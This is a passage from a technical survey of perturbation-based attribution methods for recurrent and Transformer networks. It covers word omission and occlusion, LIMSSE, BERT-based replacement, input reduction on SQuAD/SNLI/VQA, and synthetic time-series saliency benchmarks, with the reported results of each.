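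Redundancy causes the same problem outside recurrent networks. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes it for models that answer questions about long illustrated documents. If the fact needed for an answer is repeated, masking the first copy can leave the answer unchanged. One remedy is to remove words jointly. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a classifier of user requests learned from training data with two planted words, either of which was enough for a certain label. Measures that compare the joint effect of two words with their separate effects, across many subsets of the other words, recovered this redundancy, but they require many more runs of the network.

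### Broken sentences

Poerner and colleagues propose a second cause for the verb-number results. One-word omission found the subject 79–81% of the time, compared with 85–91% for one-word occlusion. They assume that deleting a word disrupts the sentence's structure too much, and that replacing it with a vector of zeros is less disruptive because it preserves the word's position.

If we delete "link" from the example, the input becomes "the provided by the editor above". The remaining noun, "editor", is also singular, so the network may well still predict a singular verb, and "link" gets a low score. The deletion itself creates this redundancy by breaking the syntax, since "editor" could not be the subject while "link" was present. Deleting a grammatical word such as "by" may also change how the network processes the rest of the input, giving that word a high score.

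The gap between the methods matters most for wrong predictions, where people are most likely to want an explanation. The verb-number test had about 20,000 of these. Each mistake should come from a noun with the wrongly predicted number, so Poerner and colleagues counted a hit when a method ranked such a noun highest. The hit rate was 44–50% for one-word occlusion, 43–45% for omission and 52–63% for LRP, against 12–13% for choosing a random word.

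Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, found the same problem with GRUs and LSTMs trained to predict sentiment. Deleting some irrelevant words or phrases caused a large drop in the predicted probability, which they attributed to grammatical errors rather than a change in meaning. They therefore deleted only whole sentences when they tested explanations by deletion.

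An input can also be necessary for a task without containing the answer. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt with a question and supporting passages. Removing the question disrupts the model's output whatever the passages contain, so perturbation may assign nearly all the importance to the question.

### LIMSSE, a linear model of short substrings

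Poerner and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, LIMSSE. It adapts LIME, a widely used surrogate method, to networks that are sensitive to word order. LIME usually removes scattered words from the input. LIMSSE instead draws 3,000 substrings of one to six consecutive words from the text and runs the network on each substring by itself. It then looks for one weight per word such that the weights in a substring add up to the network's output for it:

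$$\min_{v}\; \sum_{n=1}^{3000} \Big(\sum_{t \in Z_n} v_t - F(Z_n)\Big)^2$$

Here $Z_n$ is the $n$-th substring, $F$ is the network's score for the class in question, and the weight $v_t$ is the attribution of word $t$. A cruder version that uses only the predicted label of each substring did worse in almost every test, because it can't distinguish strong evidence from weak.

LIMSSE was the best method, or within five points of the best, on all ten combinations of hybrid documents and networks. On the hand-marked posts, it scored 0.76 with the LSTM, compared with 0.19 for one-word occlusion on the same network.

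The redundancy example shows why. Suppose "delicious" and "wonderful" are in different sentences, more than five positions apart. No substring contains both, and every substring with either of them produces an output of 1. A weight of 1 for these two words and 0 for all others fits perfectly. Omission measures the effect of removing a word from the whole document, which may be zero when there is plenty of other evidence. LIMSSE measures what the word contributes when most of that evidence is absent.

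LIMSSE's short fragments, however, lose everything that depends on a longer context. On verb-number prediction, LIMSSE scored 0.62 to 0.67, about the same as choosing the last word before the verb. One test sentence contains the phrase "detailed information about the return of the christian religion to the islands" a few words before the verb. The subject is "information", but LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns wherever they stood. The network processes a fragment ending in "the christian religion" like the start of a sentence with a singular subject, and no six-word fragment can show that "religion" is part of a longer phrase about "information".

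LIMSSE feeds the network inputs that are at least as unnatural as a document with one word missing. Its success on documents is further evidence that unfamiliar inputs alone don't ruin attributions. The quality of attributions seems to depend on whether the network's response to a fragment still reflects the evidence in it. The response mostly does so for topic and sentiment, but often doesn't for grammar.

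Ordinary LIME did less well in a test by Du and colleagues. They collected 177 short reviews that each contained a clearly positive and a clearly negative adjective, and checked whether the positive one got the higher score for the positive class. It did in 73–81% of reviews with LIME, depending on the network and the dataset, and in 84–93% with their own method. Their method leaves the input unchanged and tracks how much each step adds to the hidden state and how much of that later gates let through.

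### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

If blanks and gaps break the sentence, an obvious remedy is to put another plausible word in the gap. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, do this with BERT, a Transformer trained to guess hidden words. BERT gives every word $w$ in its vocabulary a probability of appearing at position $i$, given the rest of the sentence, $x_{\setminus i}$. The network under study then classifies the sentence with each candidate in place, and the method averages the results:

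$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(y \mid x_{\setminus i},\, w)$$

The attribution is the difference between the log-odds of the original prediction and those of this average. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001, but explaining each word still takes an average of 791 runs of the network.

In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Blanking the second comma lowers this to 0.890, which gives the comma an unjustifiably high score of about 2.5 on the log-odds scale. The averaging method also considers unusual replacements such as "not", which would lower the prediction to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the average.

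Kim and colleagues explained the predictions of an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT on film reviews, and of another LSTM on pairs of sentences. Their method gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 from blanking. But they don't break down this comparison by network, so we can't tell how much their method helped with the LSTM.

Harbecke and Alt arrived at nearly the same method in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020). They imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the label, so every word looks important. Deleting a word from a negative sentence leaves the label negative, so no word looks important. In both cases the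 scores reflect the classifier's reaction to bad grammar.

They tested only RoBERTa, a Transformer similar to BERT. Their scores had a correlation with those from deletion of 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The methods disagree most on the last task, which makes sense because deleting a word can change the correct answer there. The correlations don't show which method is right, though.

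Plausible replacements can also expose some redundant evidence. In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", deleting "forced" leaves other negative words, and RoBERTa still classifies the phrase as negative. Replacing "forced" with "beautiful" or "warm" makes the prediction positive. The method therefore gives "forced" a high score, but only because some of the likely replacements are positive. Neutral replacements would not expose the redundancy.

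Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found no evidence in *Double Trouble* that replacing words works better than simply deleting them. Kim and colleagues had reported an advantage for replacement on a test that also used BERT to replace words, which favours a method that does the same. When Pham and colleagues retrained classifiers without the words each method ranked highest, the two methods performed equally well, except in one comparison where deletion did better. Deletion also agreed better with human annotations.

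Pham and colleagues also point out a flaw in the method. If BERT is certain of the missing word, the original sentence dominates the average over BERT's replacements, and the word's score is close to zero regardless of how the classifier uses it. In a sentence about hot air balloons, "hot", "air" and "balloons" all scored close to zero, even after the classifier's last layer had been randomised. The problem is not rare, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49–65% of the time on their three datasets.

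In verb-number prediction, a replacement model given the verb "encourages" would produce mostly singular subjects, so "link" would get a score near zero. The model would have to be given only the words before the verb, as the network is.

Pham and colleagues tested only BERT classifiers. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, so replacing the word had little accuracy to restore. LIME's samples, with about half the words missing, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points, and for these samples BERT's replacements helped somewhat on the retraining test. Pham and colleagues' conclusion about single words may not apply to recurrent networks, because blanking or deleting a word could harm them more.

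*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) has the best comparison of the two kinds of network. To score a word, Jin, Wei and colleagues use a language model to replace up to ten of its neighbours, then blank the word itself, and average over 20 such contexts. Replacing the neighbours can remove a word that would otherwise have made up for the missing one. They then compare the scores with the weights of a simple classifier that only counts words.

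On film reviews, plain occlusion had a correlation with those weights of 0.65 for an LSTM and 0.22 for BERT. Resampling the neighbours raised these to 0.72 and 0.63. On Yelp reviews, resampling raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.77 for the LSTM and from 0.38 to 0.70 for BERT. Plain occlusion therefore did much worse on BERT, which has no recurrence, than on the LSTM in both sentiment tasks, but it did better on BERT in a third task, identifying relations between people and organisations.

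This comparison somewhat favours the resampling method, because a word-counting classifier gives a word the same weight in every sentence, and averaging over contexts makes a word's scores more alike across sentences. Feeding the LSTM one word at a time and recording its output gave 0.79 on Yelp, slightly more than resampling. This is close to what LIMSSE does with its shortest substrings.

### Adding a limited amount of noise

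*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) keeps every word but disturbs its vector slightly with random noise. For each word separately, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each word in turn and scores the word by how much the probability of the original output falls. Keeping the noise too small to change the prediction is meant to keep the input close to the kind of input the model was trained on.

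In tests on six language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, Noiser clearly beat occlusion on a measure that masks parts of each word's vector in proportion to the word's score. That measure itself perturbs word vectors, so it may favour methods like Noiser that do the same. In another test, a different language model had to complete the text from only the top-scoring half of its words. It was right 51% of the time with words chosen by occlusion and 45% with words chosen by Noiser.

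All six models are Transformers. In a recurrent network whose memory fades quickly, one of the last words would probably set the noise limit, because its noise has the fewest steps to fade. The same amount of noise on an early word might then barely affect the output.

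## Reading comprehension questions cut down to one or two words

If an attribution method scores words correctly, we should be able to delete the low-scoring words and keep the ones that explain the prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried this on three networks that read text with LSTMs in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. The predictions stayed the same, but the remaining words were mostly nonsense. One network correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage about Nikola Tesla. It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence (the probability it assigned to the answer) rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

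### Deleting words until the answer changes

Feng and colleagues call the procedure input reduction. It uses one-word omission to score each word by how much the network's confidence in its original prediction drops when that word is removed. It then deletes the word with the lowest score, scores the remaining words again, and repeats until any further deletion would change the prediction. The lowest score can be negative, in which case deleting the word makes the network more confident.

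Feng and colleagues estimated the scores with Gradient × Input, summed over each word's vector, so that they didn't have to run the model separately for each word at every step. They report that this selected the same words as trying every deletion.

Always deleting the lowest-scoring word may not lead to the shortest text, so the method uses a beam search, which follows several reduced versions in parallel. At each step it can delete any of the five lowest-scoring words, or fewer once the text is down to seven words.

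| Task | Input | Text to shorten | Recurrent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | A passage and a question about it | The question | Two-way LSTM (DrQA) |
| SNLI, textual entailment | Two sentences, where the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither | The second sentence | Two-way LSTMs, which read both sentences and combine the comparisons between them (BiMPM) |
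| VQA, questions about images | An image and a question | The question | LSTM for the question, alongside a convolutional network for the image |

The rest of the input stayed intact. On SQuAD, where the network answers by marking words in the passage, it had to mark exactly the same words after every deletion.

### How people did on the shortened texts

The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The networks' confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third. Their accuracy could not fall, because the procedure rejects any deletion that changes the prediction. The extent of the deletions needs explaining.

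Feng and colleagues then gave one group of people the full texts of 200 correctly answered examples from each task, and gave another group the shortened texts. In a second experiment, people saw the original with two shortened versions and chose between the two. One version came from input reduction, and the other had the same number of words deleted at random.

| Task | Human accuracy, full text (%) | Human accuracy, shortened text (%) | Preferred input reduction to random deletion (%) |
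|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Accuracy barely changed on the "neither" examples, presumably because "neither" is a sensible answer when the second sentence has almost no content. People somewhat preferred the texts from input reduction on VQA, but their choices were otherwise close to even, so the shortened texts mostly looked random to them.

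### Confidence in questions that make no sense

In one SQuAD passage, the Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The table shows how input reduction shortened a question about this passage. The last column gives the network's confidence in the first and last words of its answer, "Stanford University".

| Question | Next word to go | Confidence |
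|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | | 0.40, 0.50 |

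"Broncos" is the first word removed, although it is the only word that identifies the team in the question. Scoring words by omission would give it a low score, and Feng and colleagues argue that this is "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself". They are right about this example, because the network did not need "Broncos" and a high score would have hidden that. The network may have matched "practice" with "practiced", which appears only in the sentence about the Broncos, though this is a guess.

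However, omission on the full question can't expose every such problem. Sometimes the network becomes insensitive to the loss of an essential word only after a few other words have been removed, and the scores for the full question don't reveal this.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards the network for assigning a high probability to the right answer on complete questions, but it never trains the network to lower its confidence on fragments. This is a version of the out-of-distribution explanation, although here the output stays the same when it should change, whereas in the subtraction task blanking a distractor changed an output that should have stayed the same.

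Overconfidence often gets worse late in training, as a network's probabilities grow more extreme without becoming more accurate. Feng and colleagues therefore ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD network saved after each pass through the training data. The earlier versions gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have helped. They also argue against the usual correction, which rescales all of a network's probabilities by one common factor, because it treats fragments the same way as full questions.

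### Why the top score can become the bottom score

Another SQuAD passage describes a contest sponsored by QuickBooks in which a coffee company won a free Super Bowl commercial. The question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After input reduction deleted "contest", "advertisement" had the highest omission score and "QuickBooks" the lowest. The procedure then deleted "QuickBooks", and "advertisement" became the least important word.

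Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, and second-order sensitivity is how much the scores change. A word can have little effect on the output and a large effect on the scores of other words. An invented network shows how:

| Words in the question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| "advertisement" and "QuickBooks" | 0.90 |
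| "advertisement" only | 0.89 |
| "QuickBooks" only | 0.50 |
| neither | 0.88 |

In the full question, "advertisement" scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and "QuickBooks" scores 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01. Removing "QuickBooks" lowers the score of "advertisement" to 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. If all the other words score between 0.05 and 0.30 both times, "advertisement" drops from first place to last, even though removing "QuickBooks" changed the confidence by only 0.01. A network might behave like this if "QuickBooks" drew it towards a different answer when "advertisement" was missing.

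The size of the jump is the interaction between the two words. Write $F_{aq}$ for the output with both words, $F_a$ and $F_q$ for the output with only one of them, and $F_0$ for the output with neither:

$$I = F_{aq} - F_a - F_q + F_0 = 0.90 - 0.89 - 0.50 + 0.88 = 0.39$$

The new score of "advertisement" is its old score minus $I$. In a network that adds up a separate contribution from each word, $I$ is always zero, so deleting one word never changes another's score. Recurrent networks have gates that multiply signals, which creates interactions between words. Attention and ordinary nonlinear layers also create interactions, so this cause is not specific to recurrence.

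As with redundant words, both sets of scores correctly describe the effects of single deletions but not each word's share of the prediction. Feng and colleagues inferred the interactions from the shifting scores rather than measuring them directly. *SPEX* (2025) presents a method that searches for interactions in large language models. In "never fails", for example, methods that score each word on its own credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, although the positive meaning comes from the combination. *SPEX* reconstructed the models' outputs about 20% more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

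### Training for uncertainty on fragments

To reduce overconfidence, Feng and colleagues shortened all the training examples by input reduction and trained the networks further. The new objective was to maximise

$$\sum_{(\mathbf{x},y)} \log f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big)$$

Here $f(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ is the probability that the network assigns to answer $y$ for input $\mathbf{x}$. The first sum covers the ordinary examples and rewards correct answers. The second covers the shortened examples $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ and rewards high entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly the network spreads probability over the possible answers. With two possible answers, the entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for a split of 0.99 to 0.01. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

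| Task | Words left, before the extra training | Words left, after it | Accuracy on full texts, before (%) | Accuracy on full texts, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Accuracy on full texts hardly changed, and input reduction now stopped earlier. It shortened the Tesla question to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's F1 on the shortened SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Longer fragments are easier to answer anyway, but people also preferred the reduced questions to random deletions of the same length in 62.75% of cases, up from 53.70%. On VQA that preference did not change.

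As a control, Feng and colleagues ran the same extra training on texts with randomly deleted words, and the fragments from input reduction did not get longer. Lengthening them apparently requires training on the particular fragments on which the network is overconfident. The experiment does not show whether omission scores on full questions became more accurate or more stable, which users of the explanations would want to know.

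The extra training may also make models worse at answering questions from other datasets, which the original tests would not have detected. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) used a simplified version of the training on BERT. People could then answer 43.5% of the shortened questions exactly right, up from 32.0%. But F1 on questions from other datasets fell by an average of 2.7 points across training sets, with large differences between datasets.

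Another remedy leaves the training unchanged and replaces confidence with a different measure of certainty. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) compares the network's internal representation of a text with those of the training examples. Its measure, conformity, is the share of the 75 nearest training examples at each layer that belong to the predicted class. A word's score is the fall in conformity when the word is deleted. On film reviews, predicting by nearest neighbours was 86.6% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary LSTM.

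Conformity highlighted an average of 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 for confidence. In 66 positive reviews where "terribly" only added emphasis, as in "terribly impressive", confidence usually ranked it as the most or second most negative word, while conformity ranked it around eighth. Conformity's ranking agrees better with human readers, but the ordinary LSTM may have treated "terribly" as negative, in which case the confidence scores reflected the model correctly. Conformity also sometimes gives no word a significant score when a review expresses the same sentiment several times.

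### Training with most of the words hidden

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) instead trained networks to predict the correct label from incomplete text. They argue that a network's response to an unfamiliar input depends partly on its random starting weights and its designers' choices, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

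Their example is a BERT model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, we replace the word with BERT's mask token. Every perturbed input is then the same lone mask token, so every attribution depends on the model's output for an input that never appeared in training.

Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with 50%, 80%, 90% or 95% of its tokens hidden at random, and kept the original label. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with hidden words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between deleting words, replacing them with zeros and replacing them with the marker. Similar differences complicated the earlier comparisons of omission and occlusion.

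Training with hidden words also made it harder to find fragments on which BERT was confident. Hase and colleagues tried many small random subsets of the words in each SNLI example and kept the one on which BERT was most confident. BERT's confidence on the kept subsets was on average 1.5 points higher than on the full text after ordinary training, and 15.4 points lower after training with hidden words.

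Keeping the label can make a network less confident. If a fragment contains no information about the label, the same fragment will occur with different labels, and the network does best by spreading its probability over them. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that random deletions did not help. The two experiments used different networks, training objectives and tests, so we can't tell what accounts for the difference.

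Training with hidden inputs also changes what an attribution measures. Suppose we train the subtraction LSTM on sequences with blanks, and its numbers are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If we blank the 0.9 in 0.9 − 0.6, the best prediction is the average result, 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. The 0.9 then gets a score of 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, which is how far it exceeds the average of 0.75. This score is sensible, but the original test required 0.9. Hase and colleagues tested only Transformers, so we don't know how well their training works on an LSTM.

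### Input reduction without recurrence

Longpre and colleagues repeated input reduction on Transformers. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 with BERT and 2.65 with XLNet, compared with 2.04 with the LSTM-based DrQA. BERT was more confident on the shortened question than on the full one in 85% of cases. In 40% of cases on SQuAD, nothing was left of the question, so the passage alone was enough to produce the answer. These results make it very unlikely that recurrence is the main cause.

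Longpre and colleagues also dispute that overconfidence is the cause. Pretrained Transformers generally have more reliable confidence scores than older networks, yet the questions shortened using them are no easier for people to understand. This shows that more reliable confidence in general doesn't solve the problem, but Feng and colleagues used "overconfidence" to mean that a model is more confident when given a meaningless fragment than when given the full question.

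Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, similarly found that three standard methods for making confidence more reliable barely changed how a Transformer responded to scrambled text, while training it to make high-entropy predictions on such text changed its responses a lot.

However, the fragments may contain useful information that people don't recognise. When Longpre and colleagues trained the same model with different random seeds, the overlap between its shortened questions was 57%, compared with 14% for random deletions. Fragments found with a model trained on one dataset also worked fairly well for models trained on others.

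Gupta and colleagues compared recurrent networks with Transformers. They sorted, shuffled, deleted or replaced words in one sentence of a pair and checked how often each network kept its original prediction about how the two sentences were related. Two LSTM-based networks kept it in 73.5% and 75.8% of cases, and nine Transformers in 67.1–73.5%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. The LSTMs were slightly worse at changing their predictions when the words changed, but they also differed from the Transformers in pretraining, so the small gap may not be due to recurrence.

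Image classifiers behave similarly. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that convolutional networks could make confident predictions with 95% of an image masked, when people could see nothing relevant in what remained.

Scores also jump in networks without recurrence. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) searched for synonyms that changed the attributions but not the predicted class. They succeeded with a convolutional network, two kinds of LSTM and three Transformers. In one news story, replacing a few words lowered the correlation between the old and new attributions to −0.07, while the network's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. The attributions came from gradients and attention weights, so the problem also affects methods that don't rely on perturbation.

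No one seems to have published a repeat of the original experiment on current large language models. In the closest recent work, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt while requiring the model's output to stay equivalent. Across six language models, they could remove an average of 65.3% of the characters. The remaining text, mostly labels, constraints and logical expressions, was more recognisable than in the original experiment, and a person can still follow it. They did not shorten the inputs that came after the examples, so the experiment does not show how far a question can be shortened.

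*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) shortened the questions for eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It removed words by grammatical class, for example keeping only nouns and numbers, and accuracy fell steeply under the strictest rules. Feng and colleagues searched for deletions that preserved the answer, while *CAVEWOMAN* applied fixed rules, so the two results don't contradict each other. The newer models might still give the same answers to some short fragments.

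Overconfidence, at least, persists. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that were unanswerable or lacked necessary information. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on them. This supports the idea behind conformity, that a network's internal representations can contain information about its uncertainty that its output doesn't show.

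However, a correct answer from a fragment is not always a fault. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines 12 reasoning models that saw the answer choices without the question. Some of their successes came from reasonable strategies such as recalling facts and eliminating choices. The same may be true of some shortened VQA questions. Feng and colleagues' procedure cut "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", and the network still answered "yellow", which is a reasonable guess when the picture shows a yellow flower.

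## Synthetic time series in which the informative inputs are known

Unlike text, sensor readings and medical recordings contain many measurements, or features, at each time step, so an attribution has to identify both the right step and the right feature within it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated random series and added a signal in known places. On an LSTM, none of the attribution methods they tried was clearly better than a random ranking. Across all the networks, the methods tended to find the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every feature in them.

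### Seventy datasets with a planted signal

Each example is a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. Each feature is a separate random series from one of seven processes, such as Gaussian noise, a noisy sine wave, or a series in which each value depends on the previous one. In most designs, only one region of the grid is informative about the class. Positive examples have 1 added to every number in that region, and negative examples have 1 subtracted.

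Ten designs for the region, combined with the seven processes, give 70 datasets:

- Middle Box has a box in the centre of the grid. It covers more than 35% of the numbers in the normal version and less than 10% in the small one.
- Moving Box has the same two sizes, but the box's position changes from example to example.
- Rare Time has a signal in most features for a short stretch, and Rare Feature has one in a few features for most of the series. Both cover less than 5% of the numbers, and both have a fixed and a moving version.
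- The two positional designs make the class depend on where the signal is, in time or among the features, instead of on its sign.

Ismail and colleagues also used images of handwritten digits, treating one axis as time. They trained an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM with direct access to earlier inputs, a Transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters along the time axis and has no hidden state. They report results only for networks that were more than 95% accurate.

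They compared six gradient-based methods with occlusion, ablation, permutation and Shapley value sampling. Occlusion replaces a block of neighbouring inputs with a baseline, while ablation replaces single inputs or chosen groups. Permutation replaces an input with its value in another example. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be added.

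The perturbation methods seem to have been a late addition. NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper and published its reviews, in which one reviewer complained that the submitted version relied entirely on gradients. The reviewer wanted to see simple masking too, because it might do better.

### What the scores are compared with

To test an attribution, Ismail and colleagues take the highest-scoring inputs that together make up a share $d$ of the total score, for $d$ from 0 to 100%. They replace these inputs with new values from the same random process and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. This avoids the blanks that caused trouble in the subtraction task, although the network still never saw a box with some of its values replaced in training.

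They also compare the selected inputs with the planted region:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S_{\text{hit}}}{S_{\text{hit}} + S_{\text{false}}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{S_{\text{hit}}}{S_{\text{hit}} + S_{\text{missed}}}$$

$S_{\text{hit}}$ is the total score of the selected inputs inside the region, $S_{\text{false}}$ is the total score of the selected inputs outside it, and $S_{\text{missed}}$ is the total score of the unselected inputs inside it. Each measure is averaged over the values of $d$.

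This version of recall is less useful than precision because it has a serious weakness. An informative input with a score of zero adds nothing to $S_{\text{missed}}$, so overlooking it does not lower recall. A method that gives equal scores to half of the box and zero to everything else has the same recall as one that scores the whole box equally.

A network may also use only part of the planted signal. With Gaussian noise, the sign of the sum of just three informative numbers from a Middle Box example gives the right class about 96% of the time, and the normal box contains more than 875 such numbers. A network could therefore pass the 95% threshold while ignoring nearly all of the box, and an accurate attribution would then leave most of the box blank. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need every informative feature, which is why they measure accuracy as well. The arithmetic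 task did not have this problem, because a network must use both numbers to subtract them correctly.

### Results for the LSTM and the other networks

The LSTM's accuracy fell at about the same rate whether Ismail and colleagues replaced the inputs a method ranked highest or inputs chosen at random. They conclude that an LSTM is very hard to interpret whichever method is used. They plot these results as curves and give no averages for the LSTM, so it is hard to tell how close each method was to random.

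Redundancy in the data could produce such curves. If hundreds of input values carry the same information, accuracy may hold up until most of them are removed, regardless of the order. But the test can distinguish between methods on at least one network trained on the same data. On the TCN, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) lowered accuracy fastest on every dataset.

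However, the methods that produced the fastest falls in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a fast fall did not mean that a method had found the planted region. This can happen if the network relies on a small part of the region together with some noise, or if the replacements disturb the network for other reasons.

The type of network affected precision and recall most, and the attribution method made little difference. Perturbation methods did about as badly as gradient methods, including the plain gradient, which uses neither a baseline nor an altered input. So perturbation is unlikely to be the main cause of the low precision and recall in these tests.

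To find out where the methods went wrong, Ismail and colleagues measured how well they identified informative time steps and informative features separately. A time step counted as informative if any of its features carried a signal, and a feature counted as informative if it carried a signal at any time step. The methods did better on time steps than on features. For features, recall was very high and precision very low, because a method that gave one feature in a time step a high score tended to give the others high scores too.

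The occlusion procedure may partly explain this pattern. Its blocks could consist of several features from the same time step, and replacing them together can't show which one mattered. But this doesn't explain the same pattern in gradients, which are computed for each input separately.

The LSTM's scores also fade for early steps. Ismail's dissertation, *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series* (2022), attributes the failures on recurrent networks to this fading, and the failures on the other networks to the confusion of time and features. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) had already shown experimentally that an LSTM's attributions are better when the informative box comes late in the series.

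### The same data as an image and as a single series

Ismail and colleagues use two comparisons to argue that attribution methods fail when the input has both a time axis and a feature axis, conflating the importance of a time step with that of a feature.

In one experiment, an ordinary convolutional network was trained on the Middle Box examples as images. Its gradients were largest where an informative feature coincided with an informative time step. The TCN's gradients on the same data spread along the informative time steps, covering features with no signal.

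In the other, they cut up the digit images in different ways and trained a TCN on each version:

| Version of the digit | Features | Time steps | Attribution maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One series | 1 | 784 | Clear |
| Two series | 2 | 392 | Harder to interpret |
| One feature per image row or column | 28 | 28 | Harder to interpret |

The pixels are the same in all three versions, so the content of the data can't explain the difference. But each version requires a newly trained network, and the networks may have learned to use different pixels. Both comparisons used convolutional networks, so we can't apply the result directly to the LSTM. The comparisons do show that a network with no recurrence can fail in much the same way. Ismail and colleagues do not recommend treating time series as images, since this often makes the predictions worse.

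They leave the mathematical mechanism open. One possibility is that these networks mix the features of a step too early. An LSTM uses the input $x_t$ only through weighted sums $Wx_t$, which feed its gates and its new content. The gradient at step $t$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = W^{\top}\delta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the derivative of the output with respect to those sums. When $\delta_t$ is large, every feature with a sizeable weight in $W$ can get a large gradient, whether or not it is informative. Training could shrink the weights of the uninformative features, but it has little reason to do so if hundreds of informative numbers drown out the noise. A TCN also combines all the features in its first layer, whereas an image network's first filters look at small patches of the grid.

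This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it on the benchmark. If it is right, the networks do respond to the uninformative features, and the attributions are more accurate than their precision suggests.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the methods were better at finding time steps than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the steps first and then the features within the best ones. They call this temporal saliency rescaling ("saliency" is another word for attribution), and it works on top of any existing method. The existing method gives feature $j$ at step $s$ the score $R_{j,s}(X)$.

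1. Set all features at step $t$ to zero, compute the whole attribution map again, and add up the changes: $\Delta_t = \sum_{j,s} |R_{j,s}(X) - R_{j,s}(\bar X)|$, where $\bar X$ is the masked input.
2. If $\Delta_t$ is above a chosen threshold, mask one feature at a time and add up the changes in the same way to get $\Delta_i$ for feature $i$. If it is below the threshold, the features at that step get zero.
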